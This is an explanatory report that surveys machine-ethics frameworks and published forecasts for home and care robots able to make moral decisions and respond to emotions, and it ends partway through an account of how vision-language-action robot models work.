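# When Will Home Robots Be Able to Make Moral Decisions and Handle Emotions? Forecasts and the Reasons Behind Them

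## What exactly is being forecast?

Home robots do physical work in people's homes. The familiar ones clean floors. Engineers are also trying to build general household robots, which would do many different chores in unfamiliar homes, and care robots, which would help old or disabled people eat, move about and take their medicines. A machine that spends its days alone with a frail person will eventually face a moral question, often while the person is upset. Machine ethics, a field between philosophy and computer science, studies how to build an artificial moral agent, a machine that makes moral decisions itself rather than one merely designed to avoid harm.

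Forecasters have predicted dates for parts of this, such as household work or general AI, but nobody appears to have published a forecast for a home robot that also makes moral decisions and handles emotions. Some of the disagreement over dates comes from people having different machines in mind.

Suppose an elderly man lives alone with a care robot that his daughter arranged. One evening, the robot brings him his heart tablets and a glass of water on a tray. He pushes the tray away, says the tablets make him dizzy, and asks the robot not to tell his daughter. He is close to tears and is starting to get up from his chair.

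The robot has to detect that the situation raises a moral question, though its camera shows only a tray with two tablets still on it. It has to weigh the man's right to refuse against the harm of a missed dose, and his wish for secrecy against his daughter's expectation of being told. It has to recognize his distress and avoid making it worse. It also has to move the tray and, if he wobbles, steady him without bruising him.

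### Three abilities in one machine

An agent makes a morally rational decision when it notices the morally relevant facts, weighs the reasons they give, and acts on the result consistently. Noticing those facts is harder than it looks. Wendell Wallach, a Yale scholar of machine ethics, told Yale Scientific that a system must somehow recognise that it is in a morally significant situation, then work out which information bears on the decision and whether it has enough. How often a robot faces such situations depends on how broadly "moral" is defined. In *Consciousness and Ethics*, Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011) count any choice as moral if consideration for its effects on others influences it. By that definition, the robot already faces a moral choice when it sets the volume of its second reminder.

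In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz shows why adding a few rules is not enough for a robot to weigh its options. Suppose the robot has a simple rule to get the man to take his tablets at eight o'clock, and its designers add a list of forbidden actions that includes forcing him. Doing nothing may also be wrong, so they forbid that too and have the robot pick the best remaining action. But telling the daughter breaks a confidence, and keeping quiet may leave the man in danger. Once every option is forbidden, the robot has no permitted action left. It could fall back on whichever action scores highest on its ordinary measure of utility, but that measure may count battery charge and finished chores and leave out moral harm. Designers can add moral values to the measure, but then somebody has to supply the numbers quickly for a situation nobody foresaw.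 Scheutz concludes that a robot needs explicit representations of duties, norms and values to reason with. His argument applies most strongly to decision procedures that people write by hand, and testing is needed to find out whether it also applies to a model trained on human writing.

The second ability is emotional. Functional emotional ability means recognising people's feelings and responding suitably, whether or not the machine feels anything. Felt emotion means actually experiencing the emotion. Wallach, in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, thinks a robot among people will have to read faces and other non-verbal cues, and will need a theory of mind, which is an understanding that other people's beliefs and desires can differ from its own. The man may be less worried about the tablets than about his daughter deciding that he can no longer live alone, and a robot that misses this will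 comfort him about the wrong thing. People disagree about whether a machine can recognise and respond to feelings this well without having any.

The forecast also covers the physical skills a robot needs in an unstructured home, an ordinary dwelling that nobody has arranged for the robot and that changes from day to day, with people, pets and clutter. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, pointed out that skills children learn very young, such as finding their way around a room, had been the hardest for roboticists. The care robot needs those skills while holding a glass of water in front of an unsteady man.

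Requiring all three abilities together can make a forecast less likely to come true. Suppose a forecaster gives each ability a 50% chance of existing by some year. If the three were independent, the chance of having all of them would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. That is surely too low, because better general AI would help with all three. If the three always arrived together, the chance would be 50%. The chance of having all three can never exceed that of the least likely one, so the forecast date for the whole robot can't be earlier than the date for its slowest ability. Fitting the abilities into one affordable machine would take additional time.

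### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The most widely used classification of moral machines comes from the philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). It has four kinds of agent, and a version of each could sit in the man's living room.

An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Scheutz imagines a household example in which a cat climbs onto a stationary robot vacuum cleaner, the machine starts, and the cat jumps off and sprains a leg.

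An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety. A cash machine is one, because it checks the balance and must pay out the right amount. So is a care robot with a limit on its grip strength and a standing instruction to message the daughter after every missed dose. In our case, it would message her at once, without considering the man's request. A machine can be of more than one kind. Scheutz also puts the vacuum cleaner in this group, because its designers gave it precautions, although none covered a cat.

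An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and reasons from them to an action. When principles conflict, Moor expects it to work out a reasonable resolution. Such a robot would consider the refusal, the dizziness, the request for secrecy, the risk of missing one dose of this drug, and what the daughter has been promised. It might leave the tablets within reach, offer to call the pharmacist about the dizziness, and tell the man that it will have to report a second missed dose. Other answers are defensible, and a robot that reached one of them by reasoning from the same considerations would also be an explicit agent.

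A full ethical agent makes such judgements and also has consciousness, intentions and free will, as adult humans are ordinarily thought to. If a full agent told the daughter, the man could accuse it of betraying him. Moor suggests that people could hold an explicit agent causally responsible and then repair or reprogram it.

Moor recommended aiming for explicit agents because he thought full agents were too ambitious a goal for the time being and implicit agents not ambitious enough. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) presents its contributors' views separately, and not all of them agree with Moor. Adam Poulsen favours explicit agents for care work, but with limited moral freedom, so that the robot makes ethical decisions only in situations its designers have settled beforehand. Susan and Michael Anderson are glad that ethical machines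 fall short of full agency, because blame then stays with the people who design and build them. Alan Winfield studies explicit agents as a scientific question and is sceptical about releasing them into the world at all. A forecast of "moral robots" could refer to any of these kinds of agent.

### Autonomy and ethical sensitivity

Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen rate machines on two dimensions, autonomy and ethical sensitivity, instead of sorting them into categories. Autonomy is how much a machine can do without a person directing it. Ethical sensitivity is how far it can detect and use the morally relevant features of a situation. A hammer has neither. An aircraft autopilot has plenty of autonomy but very little sensitivity, while a program that advises doctors on medical ethics has some sensitivity but almost no autonomy.

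What they call operational morality is low on both dimensions, and the moral significance of what the machine does rests entirely with its designers and users. Functional morality is further up, and Wallach, Allen and Franklin define it as the capacity to evaluate whether the available courses of action are safe, appropriate and acceptable. Full moral agency is at the far end. According to Philosophy Now's *The Conscience Of The Machine*, a system moves from operational to functional morality when engineers can no longer predict how it will behave with new inputs.

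The medicine case falls at that step. The Yale Scientific article uses a patient who refuses medication as an example of something designers can anticipate and program for, which seems right for a refusal alone. But the man has also given a reason, asked for a secret to be kept and started to stand up. Designers can predict each of these too, but the combinations multiply too fast for them to list every one that will come up in households.

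Autonomy and sensitivity can also grow at different speeds, a danger that the scale shows more clearly than Moor's categories do. A robot that can lift a person, unlock a door and phone an ambulance, but detects only whether the tray is empty, is more worrying than a chatbot that discusses the refusal well but cannot physically do anything.

### What "human-like" and "rational" add

People often ask for robots that decide in a "human-like" and "rational" way, but these are different requirements. A rational decision takes account of the relevant facts, weighs the reasons and treats like cases alike. A human-like decision resembles one a person would make, and people are not always rational in this sense. Wallach, Allen and Franklin cite experiments in which small changes in a situation altered people's moral behaviour. A carer who respects the man's refusal on a quiet evening but overrides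 it on a busy one is acting in a human-like way without treating like cases alike.

The human standard is also vague, because two good carers could act differently in the same situation. In Scheutz's elder-care case, a patient in severe pain wants medicine, and the robot must consult a supervisor before giving it, but the wireless connection is down. Scheutz says a human carer's decision would depend on how bad the pain was, on the carer's empathy, and on how willing the carer was to break an order and justify it afterwards.

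"Human-like" can also describe how a machine reaches its decisions. Wallach does not think robots need to reach moral decisions the way humans do, as long as they are sensitive to the considerations that inform human choices. He allows that machines without our fears and prejudices might do better than we do. In its strongest sense, "human-like" means morally like us in every respect, which is Moor's full agent.

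This last reading can shift a forecast by decades. People can check for an explicit agent by watching what it does and asking for its reasons. For a full agent, they would have to establish consciousness and free will, and there is no accepted test for either in a machine. Moor thought full agents unlikely in the foreseeable future, if they ever come. The same person could sensibly answer "2040" for the explicit agent and "never" for the full one. Someone else might put the dates close together if they agreed with Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to the 2019 collection, that an AI with human-level knowledge in every domain would have reached the status of a person. The two would be disagreeing about minds, and robotics data would not settle it. Even the weaker target once looked far off. *The Future of Moral Machines* (Allen, 2011) described machines that could follow moral principles,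 let alone understand them, as a remote prospect.

### Three arrivals, and how to read a date

Even if everyone agrees on the explicit agent, "When will it arrive?" could refer to any of three events. The earliest is a laboratory demonstration in which a robot handles the refused tablets well in a mock-up flat, with an actor in the chair. Viewers should ask how many attempts the team made and whether a person was controlling the robot remotely (teleoperation). The second is a product that an ordinary family can buy and that does this work in their home. The last is wide use, which has to be defined by a number, such as one in ten households with someone over 75.

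The gaps can be long, and engineering is only part of the reason. Allen, Wallach and Smit recount that the London Underground first tested driverless trains in April 1964. Rail workers feared for their jobs, and passengers doubted the safety claims. When the three wrote about it more than forty years later, computers were driving Central Line trains through the stations but human drivers were still in the cab, even though a railway tunnel is a far more orderly place than a kitchen.

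A forecaster whose median is 2040 thinks it as likely as not that the event will have happened by then. A survey's median is usually the middle answer of the group. An interval shows the spread of a forecast. For example, an 80% interval from 2032 to 2075 leaves a 10% chance that the event comes before 2032 and a 10% chance that it comes after 2075 or never. Two people can share a median of 2040 and still disagree sharply, if one is sure of the date to within five years and the other thinks 2100 is plausible. Some surveys ask for a date on the assumption that the event will happen, which rules out "never" and makes the answers earlier.

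A forecast is hard to score without resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether it came true. In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, Wallach, Franklin and Allen cite a 2009 estimate by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that scientists could complete an artificial general intelligence, a system with broad human-level abilities, within ten years if they had adequate funding. The ten years ended in 2019, but it is hard to judge whether he was wrong because he gave no probability, he could argue that funding was inadequate, and people still disagree about what counts as general intelligence.

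### What could count as success

The best-known candidate criterion is the moral Turing test. In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge puts written questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Allen and two co-authors adapted the idea to morality in 2000. In the version that Allen, Wallach and Smit describe, the judge reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one by a human and one by a machine, with all identifying details removed. The machine fails if the judge identifies it more often than chance would predict. In our case, the judge would read descriptions of what a human carer and the robot each did about the tablets.

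Allen, Wallach and Smit worried that being indistinguishable from humans might be too low a standard. A machine can also fail such a test by giving answers that seem better than a human's, because the test measures resemblance to humans. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), people could tell at better than chance whether a human or a computer had written a moral evaluation, possibly because the computer's answers seemed better.

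*Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* (Thomas and Hussain, 2023) objects that versions of the test measure how well an agent talks, when morality is mainly about what it does. The version with paired descriptions partly answers this objection, since the descriptions concern actions. But the judge still only reads about those actions, and a report that the robot "helped him back into his chair" leaves out how hard it gripped his arm. A system could also imitate the right conduct on the tested cases while reasoning poorly, and then go wrong on the next one.

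Bohn defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) as a test of sufficiency. Passing would be good evidence that an AI can act morally, but failing would not show that it can't. This solves the problem of the machine that fails by being too good, but not the problem of the missing grip on the arm. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot replied to him, and he answered her in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025), so the matter is still open. Despite its similar name, Robert Sparrow's *The Turing triage test* is about whether it could ever be reasonable to save a machine in place of a human being. That question concerns a machine's moral standing, which a robot would not need in order to handle the tablets faultlessly.

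Moor would rather ask the robot to justify its decisions, because people disagree too much about the right answers for simple comparison to work. He would credit it with competence one area at a time, and only where its reasons were as good as those of good human decision-makers. He also cautions that even if a robot were competent to choose someone's next meal, she could still rightly prefer to choose for herself. Similarly, the man decides whether to swallow the tablets, and the robot has to respond well to his decision.

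The natural criterion for a home robot is its conduct over time. A demanding test might place robots in fifty homes their makers had never seen, for six months, with no remote operators. Independent assessors would record injuries, moral situations the robots missed, whether they treated similar cases alike, and what reasons they gave, then compare the results with the record of human carers. Fifty homes for 180 days is 9,000 days of service. Even if no serious injury occurred, the usual statistical rule (divide three by the number of trials) would only let the assessors say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate was below about one in 3,000 days. That limit is equivalent to roughly one serious injury per household every eight years.

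## What dates have forecasters given?

No published forecast uses a test as demanding as that. People have forecast simpler events, such as a robot that can find its way around a house or do five kinds of chores, and their dates run from about 2029 to the late 2050s. They mostly expect robots to do housework first, then hands-on care, and to really understand people last. Some of the researchers who have worked longest on machine morality decline to give a date.

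### Housework

In the summer of 2026, the roboticist Rodney Brooks reviewed his 2018 forecasts in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. One of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. Many of his dates are labelled "no earlier than" (NET), meaning that he predicts the event will not happen before that year. He had given three dates for a robot that can get around almost any US home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between the furniture: NET 2026 for a laboratory demonstration, NET 2030 for an expensive product and NET 2035 for an affordable one. He now thinks the two product dates may be too early, because nobody has shown the ability even in a laboratory. He complains that the "homes" in videos of humanoid robots are film sets with wide walkways and no people.

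An NET date is wrong only if the event happens earlier. "NET 2035" would still be correct if the affordable model went on sale in 2060. So the risk Brooks sees must be that his dates were too hopeful, and we can't tell from them how likely he thinks 2036 or 2045 is.

Getting around the house is also only a small part of housework. Brooks's 2018 list predicts that dexterous robot hands will be generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hopes, by 2040. He was more pessimistic by March 2025, when he wrote in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that he expected the dexterity of deployed robots to remain far below that of human hands beyond 2036. He also thought walking humanoids would remain too dangerous to have close to people unless engineers developed new kinds of mechanical systems. If he means the same standard of dexterity in both forecasts, that leaves about four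 years after 2036 for robots to reach it by 2040.

Users of Metaculus, a website that combines their forecasts, are more optimistic. In late 2025 their median forecast for a "reliable and general household robot" was August 2032. Their median forecast for a robot that can change a baby's nappy was July 2041, in response to the question *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024). For the household robot, the 53 forecasters gave a 25% chance of arrival before late April 2029 and a 25% chance of arrival after June 2038.

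On Manifold, people bet on questions, mostly with play money. Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?* has almost the same wording as the Metaculus question. To count, a robot must do at least five of six kinds of chore: cleaning, laundry, dishes, cooking, looking after plants and looking after pets. It must do them as well as most people and take no more than five times as long. It may make errors that a person has to correct in no more than 5% of its chores. It must also cope with stairs, pets and glassware, and respond to verbal and non-verbal cues from the people it lives with. Responding to these cues is the only requirement that comes near emotional ability. Independent reviewers or case studies must document all this in real homes.

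Traders on the Manifold market put the chance at 67% in January 2025, 52% in July and 49% in December. Some traders argued about a promotional video of Figure 03, a humanoid robot from the US company Figure. One thought the robot could already do nearly all the laundry tasks in some form, with ironing the main exception. Another replied that an edited video shows little about whether a robot can do any of them reliably, and that the last part of a problem like this is often the hardest.

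*The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports forecasts from 65 experts from the UK and Japan, rather than from people who chose to bet. The experts estimated what percentage of the time people now spend on each of 17 domestic tasks could be automated in five years and in ten. They answered between September 2020 and June 2021, so the ten-year forecasts are for 2030 or 2031. The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer alone, see a summary of the group's answers with anonymous explanations, and can then change their own. Fifty-seven of the 65 changed at least one answer, and the estimates moved somewhat closer together.

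On average, the experts thought 39% of the time spent on a task could be automated within ten years. The figure was 44% for housework and 59% for grocery shopping, the highest of any task. The team told the experts to count any use of AI as automation, not just robots, so software that reorders the milk could count towards the 59%. The estimates don't assume that one machine does all the tasks, and the experts were supposed to judge what would be technically possible, whether or not any family owned it. The 39% also gives every task equal weight, although people spend far longer on some than on others.

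Robot makers have also given dates, though they have a commercial interest in them. Jake Dyson, chief engineer of the appliance company Dyson, told TechRadar in June 2026 that he agreed with Elon Musk that humanoid robots would be in many homes in three years. He also advised people to keep their stick vacuum cleaners for now (Ellis, 2026, *A robot vacuum cleaner is much more energy efficient than a humanoid*). Musk's company Tesla is developing a humanoid called Optimus. The forecast gives no number for "many homes", and a robot could be in a home without being much use there.

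Other makers are more cautious. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xu Xianwei of UniX AI, which wants to build a universal humanoid for the home, said that robots able to do all the housework might take five to ten years or longer. He listed safety, privacy and the lack of clear laws among the obstacles. The robots on the stand cooked about ten times more slowly than a person, according to a RIA Novosti report carried by Mail.ru. A representative of Shenzhen Knowin Intelligent said that makers would have to train each robot individually because homes are so unpredictable.

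Forecasts about sales and prices should be treated separately because they can come true even if the robots are fairly incapable. In October 2025, Metaculus users expected Tesla's robots to be on sale to US consumers in May 2029. By July 2026, the 112 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* put the chance at 74% that such a robot, able to learn new tasks from video, would cost less than $20,000. The main reasons they listed include Chinese mass production and the many robots that already cost less than that. Against this, they noted that robots still need teleoperation to learn complex tasks.

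### Physical care

Brooks's 2018 list also has a robot that can give old people several kinds of physical help, such as getting them in and out of bed, washing them and helping them use the toilet. He predicted it would arrive no earlier than 2028, two years before his date for the expensive robot that can merely get around the house. That order looks odd now, and Brooks says he was far too optimistic. He had expected research funders to respond to ageing populations, but they didn't. Nobody has yet demonstrated a robot reliably doing even one of these tasks. His forecast will therefore be correct, but he expects the robot to be "much, much further away".

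Lehdonvirta and colleagues got a similar ordering from their experts, who thought machines could take over 28% of the time spent on care within ten years, compared with 44% for housework. Physical childcare had the lowest estimate of any task, at 21%. The researchers had told the experts to consider only technical feasibility, but most of the written explanations for the low care figures were about other things, such as privacy, effects on a child's development and whether society would accept a machine in that role. One expert admitted ignoring the instruction, reasoning that what people are likely to use shapes what companies build. Some experts mentioned what the child might think of being cared for by a machine, but none mentioned what an elderly adult might think.

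The closest thing to a dated forecast for intimate care is a Metaculus question about a nappy-changing robot, which must change a small, wriggling baby reliably, safely and without help. The median forecast of July 2041 is nine years later than the one for the household robot. Part of that gap may have nothing to do with care, since the nappy robot must be on sale to the public, while the household robot could count as "developed" without being sold. The forecasters were also very unsure. A year earlier, in October 2024, their median was June 2040, with a 25% chance of arrival before mid-May 2033 and a 25% chance of arrival after early December 2060, including 5% after 2100. Only 17 people had answered by then, and 18 by late 2025.

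### Moral judgement and emotional ability

Forecasters have given far fewer dates for moral machines. The boldest forecast is from computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, who expected that in 50 years AIs would be "essentially the only really moral creatures" and that people would learn their morals from them. In *Ethics for Machines*, Hall argued that certain traits would survive as AIs evolved, including a long planning horizon. He reasoned that a mind that looks further ahead sees that cheating is likely to harm it later, especially if it is surrounded by other clever minds. The published talk is undated, but the biography beside it describes his 2005 book *Nanofuture* as new, which would put the forecast in the mid-2050s. His argument gives no reason for choosing 50 years.

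Colin Allen, who proposed the scale of autonomy and sensitivity described earlier, was less sure. In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, an interview from around 2010, he said moral agency combines quick, trained dispositions with slower review by principles, and that feelings such as regret or shame later strengthen or weaken those dispositions. He thought engineers were "a long way" from building a machine with that combination. He did not know whether building machines fully equivalent to humans would take 50 years, 100 years or forever, because nobody understands human understanding, consciousness or free will well enough to judge. Pressed to speculate, he said he would be very surprised if his grandchildren or great-grandchildren weren't surrounded by robots that could do anything a person can, which could mean the 2050s or some time in the next century.

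In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson was asked whether people should expect safe and ethical AI in the near future. He answered that he was no soothsayer, but he doubted that deep learning would bring it quickly, because deep learning needs a lot of data and he thought there was very little about ethics. That reason may have weakened since, as he was speaking before chatbots trained on vast amounts of human writing came into wide use. Susan Anderson expected that, for the foreseeable future, machines would make ethical decisions only in particular domains with a limited number of relevant considerations.

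The Andersons had already built a program for one such domain, which is close to the medicine case. A patient refuses a treatment, and the carer must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program takes scores from −2 to +2 for how far each option satisfies or violates three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. It learned a rule from cases with clear answers. The carer should challenge the refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or give up a great deal of good. If that is enough to count as making moral decisions, machines can already do it. But a person still has to notice how each option affects the duties and supply the scores, and the rule does not cover the daughter or the secret.

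Brooks again comes closest to giving a date for emotional ability. He predicts no robot that seems "as intelligent, as attentive, and as faithful, as a dog" before 2048. He also predicts that no robot will understand people as a six-year-old does, or have any real idea of its own existence, in his lifetime, by which he means before 2050. An attentive dog will often notice that its owner is upset, so the 2048 prediction covers some of functional emotional ability. A six-year-old might also grasp why the man doesn't want his daughter to know. Brooks gives no argument or probability for either date in his 2026 review, and "any real idea" could require much more than responding suitably.

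Metaculus users have also forecast when there will be a humanoid robot that the general public judges indistinguishable from humans. In December 2024, Metaculus' *When will a humanoid robot be created* (2023) had a median of 2050, with the middle half of the forecast between 2037 and 2073 and a 13% chance of a date after 2100. By September 2025 the median had moved to August 2056. These dates are a poor guide to when the care robot will arrive, because the humanoid must have convincing skin and movement, which the man in the armchair doesn't need, and it might pass for human even with dreadful judgement.

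### General AI as a substitute

Far more people have forecast general AI than robots' moral and emotional abilities, which makes the general AI forecasts a tempting substitute. About 1,800 people had answered Metaculus's question on the first general AI system by February 2026, when a copy kept by Longterm Wiki showed a median of April 2033. By late July the median was October 2032, within a few months of the date for the household robot.

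The Metaculus criteria for general AI include a long Turing test and a physical task, assembling a complicated model car from instructions. They don't include steadying a person who loses their balance, a safety record among frail people, consistent treatment of similar moral cases, a suitable response to someone close to tears, or a price that a family could afford. So the early 2030s could be right for general AI and still too early for the care robot. The date isn't a strict lower limit either, because a company could conceivably build a good household robot before any system passes all the general-AI tests.

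Manufacturing would add a delay that software does not face. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, imagine humanoids suddenly becoming able to do most manual work. Demand would be enormous because billions of people do physical work, but companies would have to build each robot, whereas they can copy software. Metaculus users seem to expect a slow start. In October 2025, the Metaculus question *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) had an estimate of 3.47 million humanoids sold for domestic tasks before 2031. An earlier Metaculus round, in November 2024, had a median of 4.7 million. Both numbers are less than a tenth of the 55 million cleaning robots that Brooks's former company has put into homes.

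### The forecasts side by side

The table lists the forecasts for each part of the target roughly by date. Dates calculated by adding a number of years to the date of a statement are approximate.

| Who | When stated | Event | Date or probability | Part of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyson, agreeing with Musk, in Ellis | June 2026 | Humanoid robots in many homes | About 2029 | Presence in homes, with no stated ability (interested parties) |
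| Metaculus | October 2025 | Tesla robots available to US consumers | May 2029 | A product on sale |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | General-purpose robot that learns from video, under $20,000, before 2030 | 74% | Price, and some ability to learn tasks |
| Manifold | December 2025 | Reliable general household robot before 2030 | 49% | Housework |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | Humanoids sold for domestic tasks before 2031 | 3.47 million | Spread through households |
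| Lehdonvirta and colleagues | 2020–21 | Share of domestic task time open to automation in ten years | 39% overall, 44% for housework, 28% for care | Housework and care, by any AI technology |
| Metaculus | Late 2025 | Reliable general household robot | August 2032 | Housework |
| UniX AI, in Mail.ru | July 2026 | Home robots that do all the housework | 2031 to 2036, or later | Housework (interested party) |
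| Brooks | 2018, reviewed 2026 | Robot that gets around almost any US home | Expensive: NET 2030. Affordable: NET 2035 | Movement in an unstructured home |
| Brooks | March 2025 | Usable robot dexterity close to that of human hands | Not by 2036 | Handling objects and people |
| Brooks | 2018, reviewed 2026 | Several kinds of physical help for old people | NET 2028, now "much, much further away" | Physical care |
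| Metaculus | Late 2025 | Robot on sale that changes nappies safely and unassisted | July 2041 | Physical care |
| Longterm Wiki, copying Metaculus | February 2026 | First general AI system | April 2033 | Substitute for general reasoning |
| Brooks | 2018 | Robot that seems as attentive as a dog | NET 2048 | Some emotional ability |
| Brooks | 2018 | Robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Understanding of people |
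| Hall | About 2005 | AIs as the only really moral creatures | Mid-2050s | Moral judgement |
| Metaculus | September 2025 | Humanoid that the public can't tell from a human | August 2056 | Resemblance to humans |
| Allen | About 2010 | Robots that can do anything a person can | Within the lives of his grandchildren or great-grandchildren | All of it |
| Anderson and colleagues | 2021 | Safe and ethical AI | No date | Moral judgement |

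### Why the dates differ

Much of the spread in dates arises because forecasters are predicting different events. Suppose that in 2029 a company lends ten families a robot that costs as much as their houses, and reviewers confirm that it does five kinds of chore within the Manifold limits. The people who bet "yes" would win, since, as one trader pointed out, the rules contain no price cap and don't require the robot to be on general sale. Brooks's NET 2030, which seems to conflict with a "yes" bet, would also hold because nobody could buy the robot.

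Making a working robot affordable could also take a long time. Brooks allowed five years between an expensive product and an affordable one. Another Manifold trader gave a reason to expect a longer gap: a robot good enough to clean a house could earn more in a shop or a warehouse, where it would work all day. Suppliers would therefore rent to businesses first and turn to homes only when businesses had all the robots they wanted, which might take decades. This argument assumes that robots stay scarce. Households wouldn't have to wait if factories could make robots faster than businesses adopted them.

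Different rules probably don't explain all of the disagreement, though. On the Metaculus figures, the household robot had roughly a 30% chance of existing by the start of 2030, if the probability is spread evenly between the April 2029 and August 2032 points. At about the same time, Manifold traders put the chance near 50% on a similarly worded question.

Forecasters also demand different levels of reliability. At a 5% failure rate, a family that gives its robot five chores a day would have to step in about once every four days, which many owners might accept. But if the man in the armchair takes his tablets twice a day, the robot would get about 36 doses a year wrong. So a robot could be reliable enough for the Manifold optimists to win their bet but still be unfit to look after him.

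Speed is a similar case. The robots on the Shanghai stand took about twice as long as the Manifold rules allow. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, finds that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people but doesn't regard this as the main obstacle, since a household robot can work while its owner is out. That is true of laundry, but a robot steadying someone who is getting out of a chair has to move at his speed. Epoch AI thinks the main obstacle is transfer, which means coping with new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. Most demonstrations show a robot that engineers have tuned for one task in one setting. People who expect transfer to improve quickly will give earlier dates for housework than people who agree with the Knowin representative that every home needs its own training.

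Forecasts also vary with who makes them. In the survey by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, experts' estimates of how much domestic task time machines could take over in ten years ranged from 9% to 72%. The UK experts averaged 42% and the Japanese experts 36%. Men were more optimistic than women in the UK, but less optimistic in Japan. The researchers tentatively suggest that Japanese men in expert jobs often leave most of the housework to their wives and so see little demand for expensive machines to do it. By profession, the averages were 42% for experts on the business side, 40% for academics and 35% for people in corporate research laboratories and start-ups, who are closest to building the technology. The sample was small and not random, and the differences may partly reflect age or something else the team didn't examine.

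That last result is hard to reconcile with the confident public statements of some robot companies. A chief executive raising money has reasons to name an early date that an engineer answering an anonymous survey does not. Brooks also has interests, since his present company, Robust AI, supplies wheeled robots to warehouses and factories, and he has years of published scepticism about humanoids to defend. His experience with real homes is still a good reason to take his navigation dates seriously, but it is less useful for judging when a machine will understand people as a child does.

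Finally, forecasts change. The Manifold probability fell by 18 points in 2025, although some fall is natural as a deadline approaches and the event hasn't happened. The forecast date for a nappy-changing robot slipped by about a year, and the date for a humanoid that passes for human slipped by about six years. But the probability of a robot under $20,000 rose on Metaculus from about 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. One reason forecasters gave for a higher probability was uncertainty about the resolution criteria, so some of them may expect a robot of modest ability to count. The forecasts about ability date from 2025, and progress in 2026 may have shifted them. The rise in the price forecast isn't evidence of such a shift, because robots can get cheaper without becoming more capable.

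### An illustrative joint forecast

These dates can't be multiplied or averaged into a forecast for all three abilities together. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that by 2040 the chance is 60% for robots that do housework and move safely in ordinary homes, 50% for machines that make sound moral decisions, and 50% for adequate functional emotional ability. If the three are independent, the chance of having them all is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%. If they coincide as much as possible, the chance rises to its maximum of 50%.

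The truth probably lies between these. For example, suppose there is an even chance that, by 2040, somebody develops AI general enough to help with all three abilities. If that happens, the chances of the three abilities are 90%, 80% and 80%. If it doesn't, they are 30%, 20% and 20%. Averaged over the two cases, the chances are still the original 60%, 50% and 50%. But the chance of having all three is now half of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 plus half of 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 29%. Almost all of that comes from the case in which general AI arrives, so a person's view of general AI can matter more to the joint forecast than their beliefs about robot hands.

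In the same example, if the chance of the household robot rose from 60% to 90% and nothing else changed, the independent estimate would rise only from 15% to 22.5%. The ceiling would stay at 50% because it depends on moral judgement and emotional ability. Forecasters have given a handful of dates and hardly any probabilities for those two abilities. Most of the dated forecasts in the table are about housework, physical care or sales.

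## How well do robots work in real homes today?

In September 2026, the US company Figure reported that its humanoid robot had succeeded in 56% of its attempts at three household jobs in 30 homes that were new to it. Families can already order a different humanoid for $20,000, though remote operators will control it at first. Nobody has shown a robot that can reliably wash a frail person or help them out of bed. Almost all the results come from companies testing their own robots, so interpreting them requires knowing how the robots work and what each company counted as a success.

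### How a robot clears a table

Most of the newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements. Google introduced the approach in July 2023 with RT-2. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* explains that Google started with a model that could already handle pictures and text, then trained it to output robot actions as well. In one experiment, researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter near photos of Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Snoop Dogg, and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, even though she appeared nowhere in its robot training data, because the model had learned what she looks like from the internet.

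*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a home version. The paper comes from Physical Intelligence, a US company that develops models to control many kinds of robot. Each robot has a wheeled base and two arms with pincer grippers. Suppose the man in the armchair asks one to clear the table after lunch. Four cameras (one facing forwards, one backwards and one on each wrist) send images to the model, which also receives the positions of the robot's joints and the man's words. The model first outputs a short written instruction for the next step, such as "pick up the plate".

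A smaller network attached to the model, called the action expert, then produces one second of movement as a list of 50 sets of targets. Each set gives positions for the arms, grippers and torso, and a speed for the wheeled base. Simple motor controllers carry out the sets in order. The model then takes in new images and repeats the cycle. If the plate is now in the gripper, the next instruction might be to put it in the sink.

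The action expert starts with random numbers and turns them into a usable movement in ten small corrections. To train it, the team blends a recorded movement with random noise:

blend = τ × movement + (1 − τ) × noise

Here τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The network learns which way to change the blend to get closer to the recording. This method suits robots because they can often do a task well in several ways. A robot can grip a plate by its left or right edge, but a network that averaged the two would aim for the middle of the plate.

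Black and colleagues write the two stages, choosing a step and then moving, as a product of probabilities:

P(movement, step | images, request) = P(movement | images, step) × P(step | images, request)

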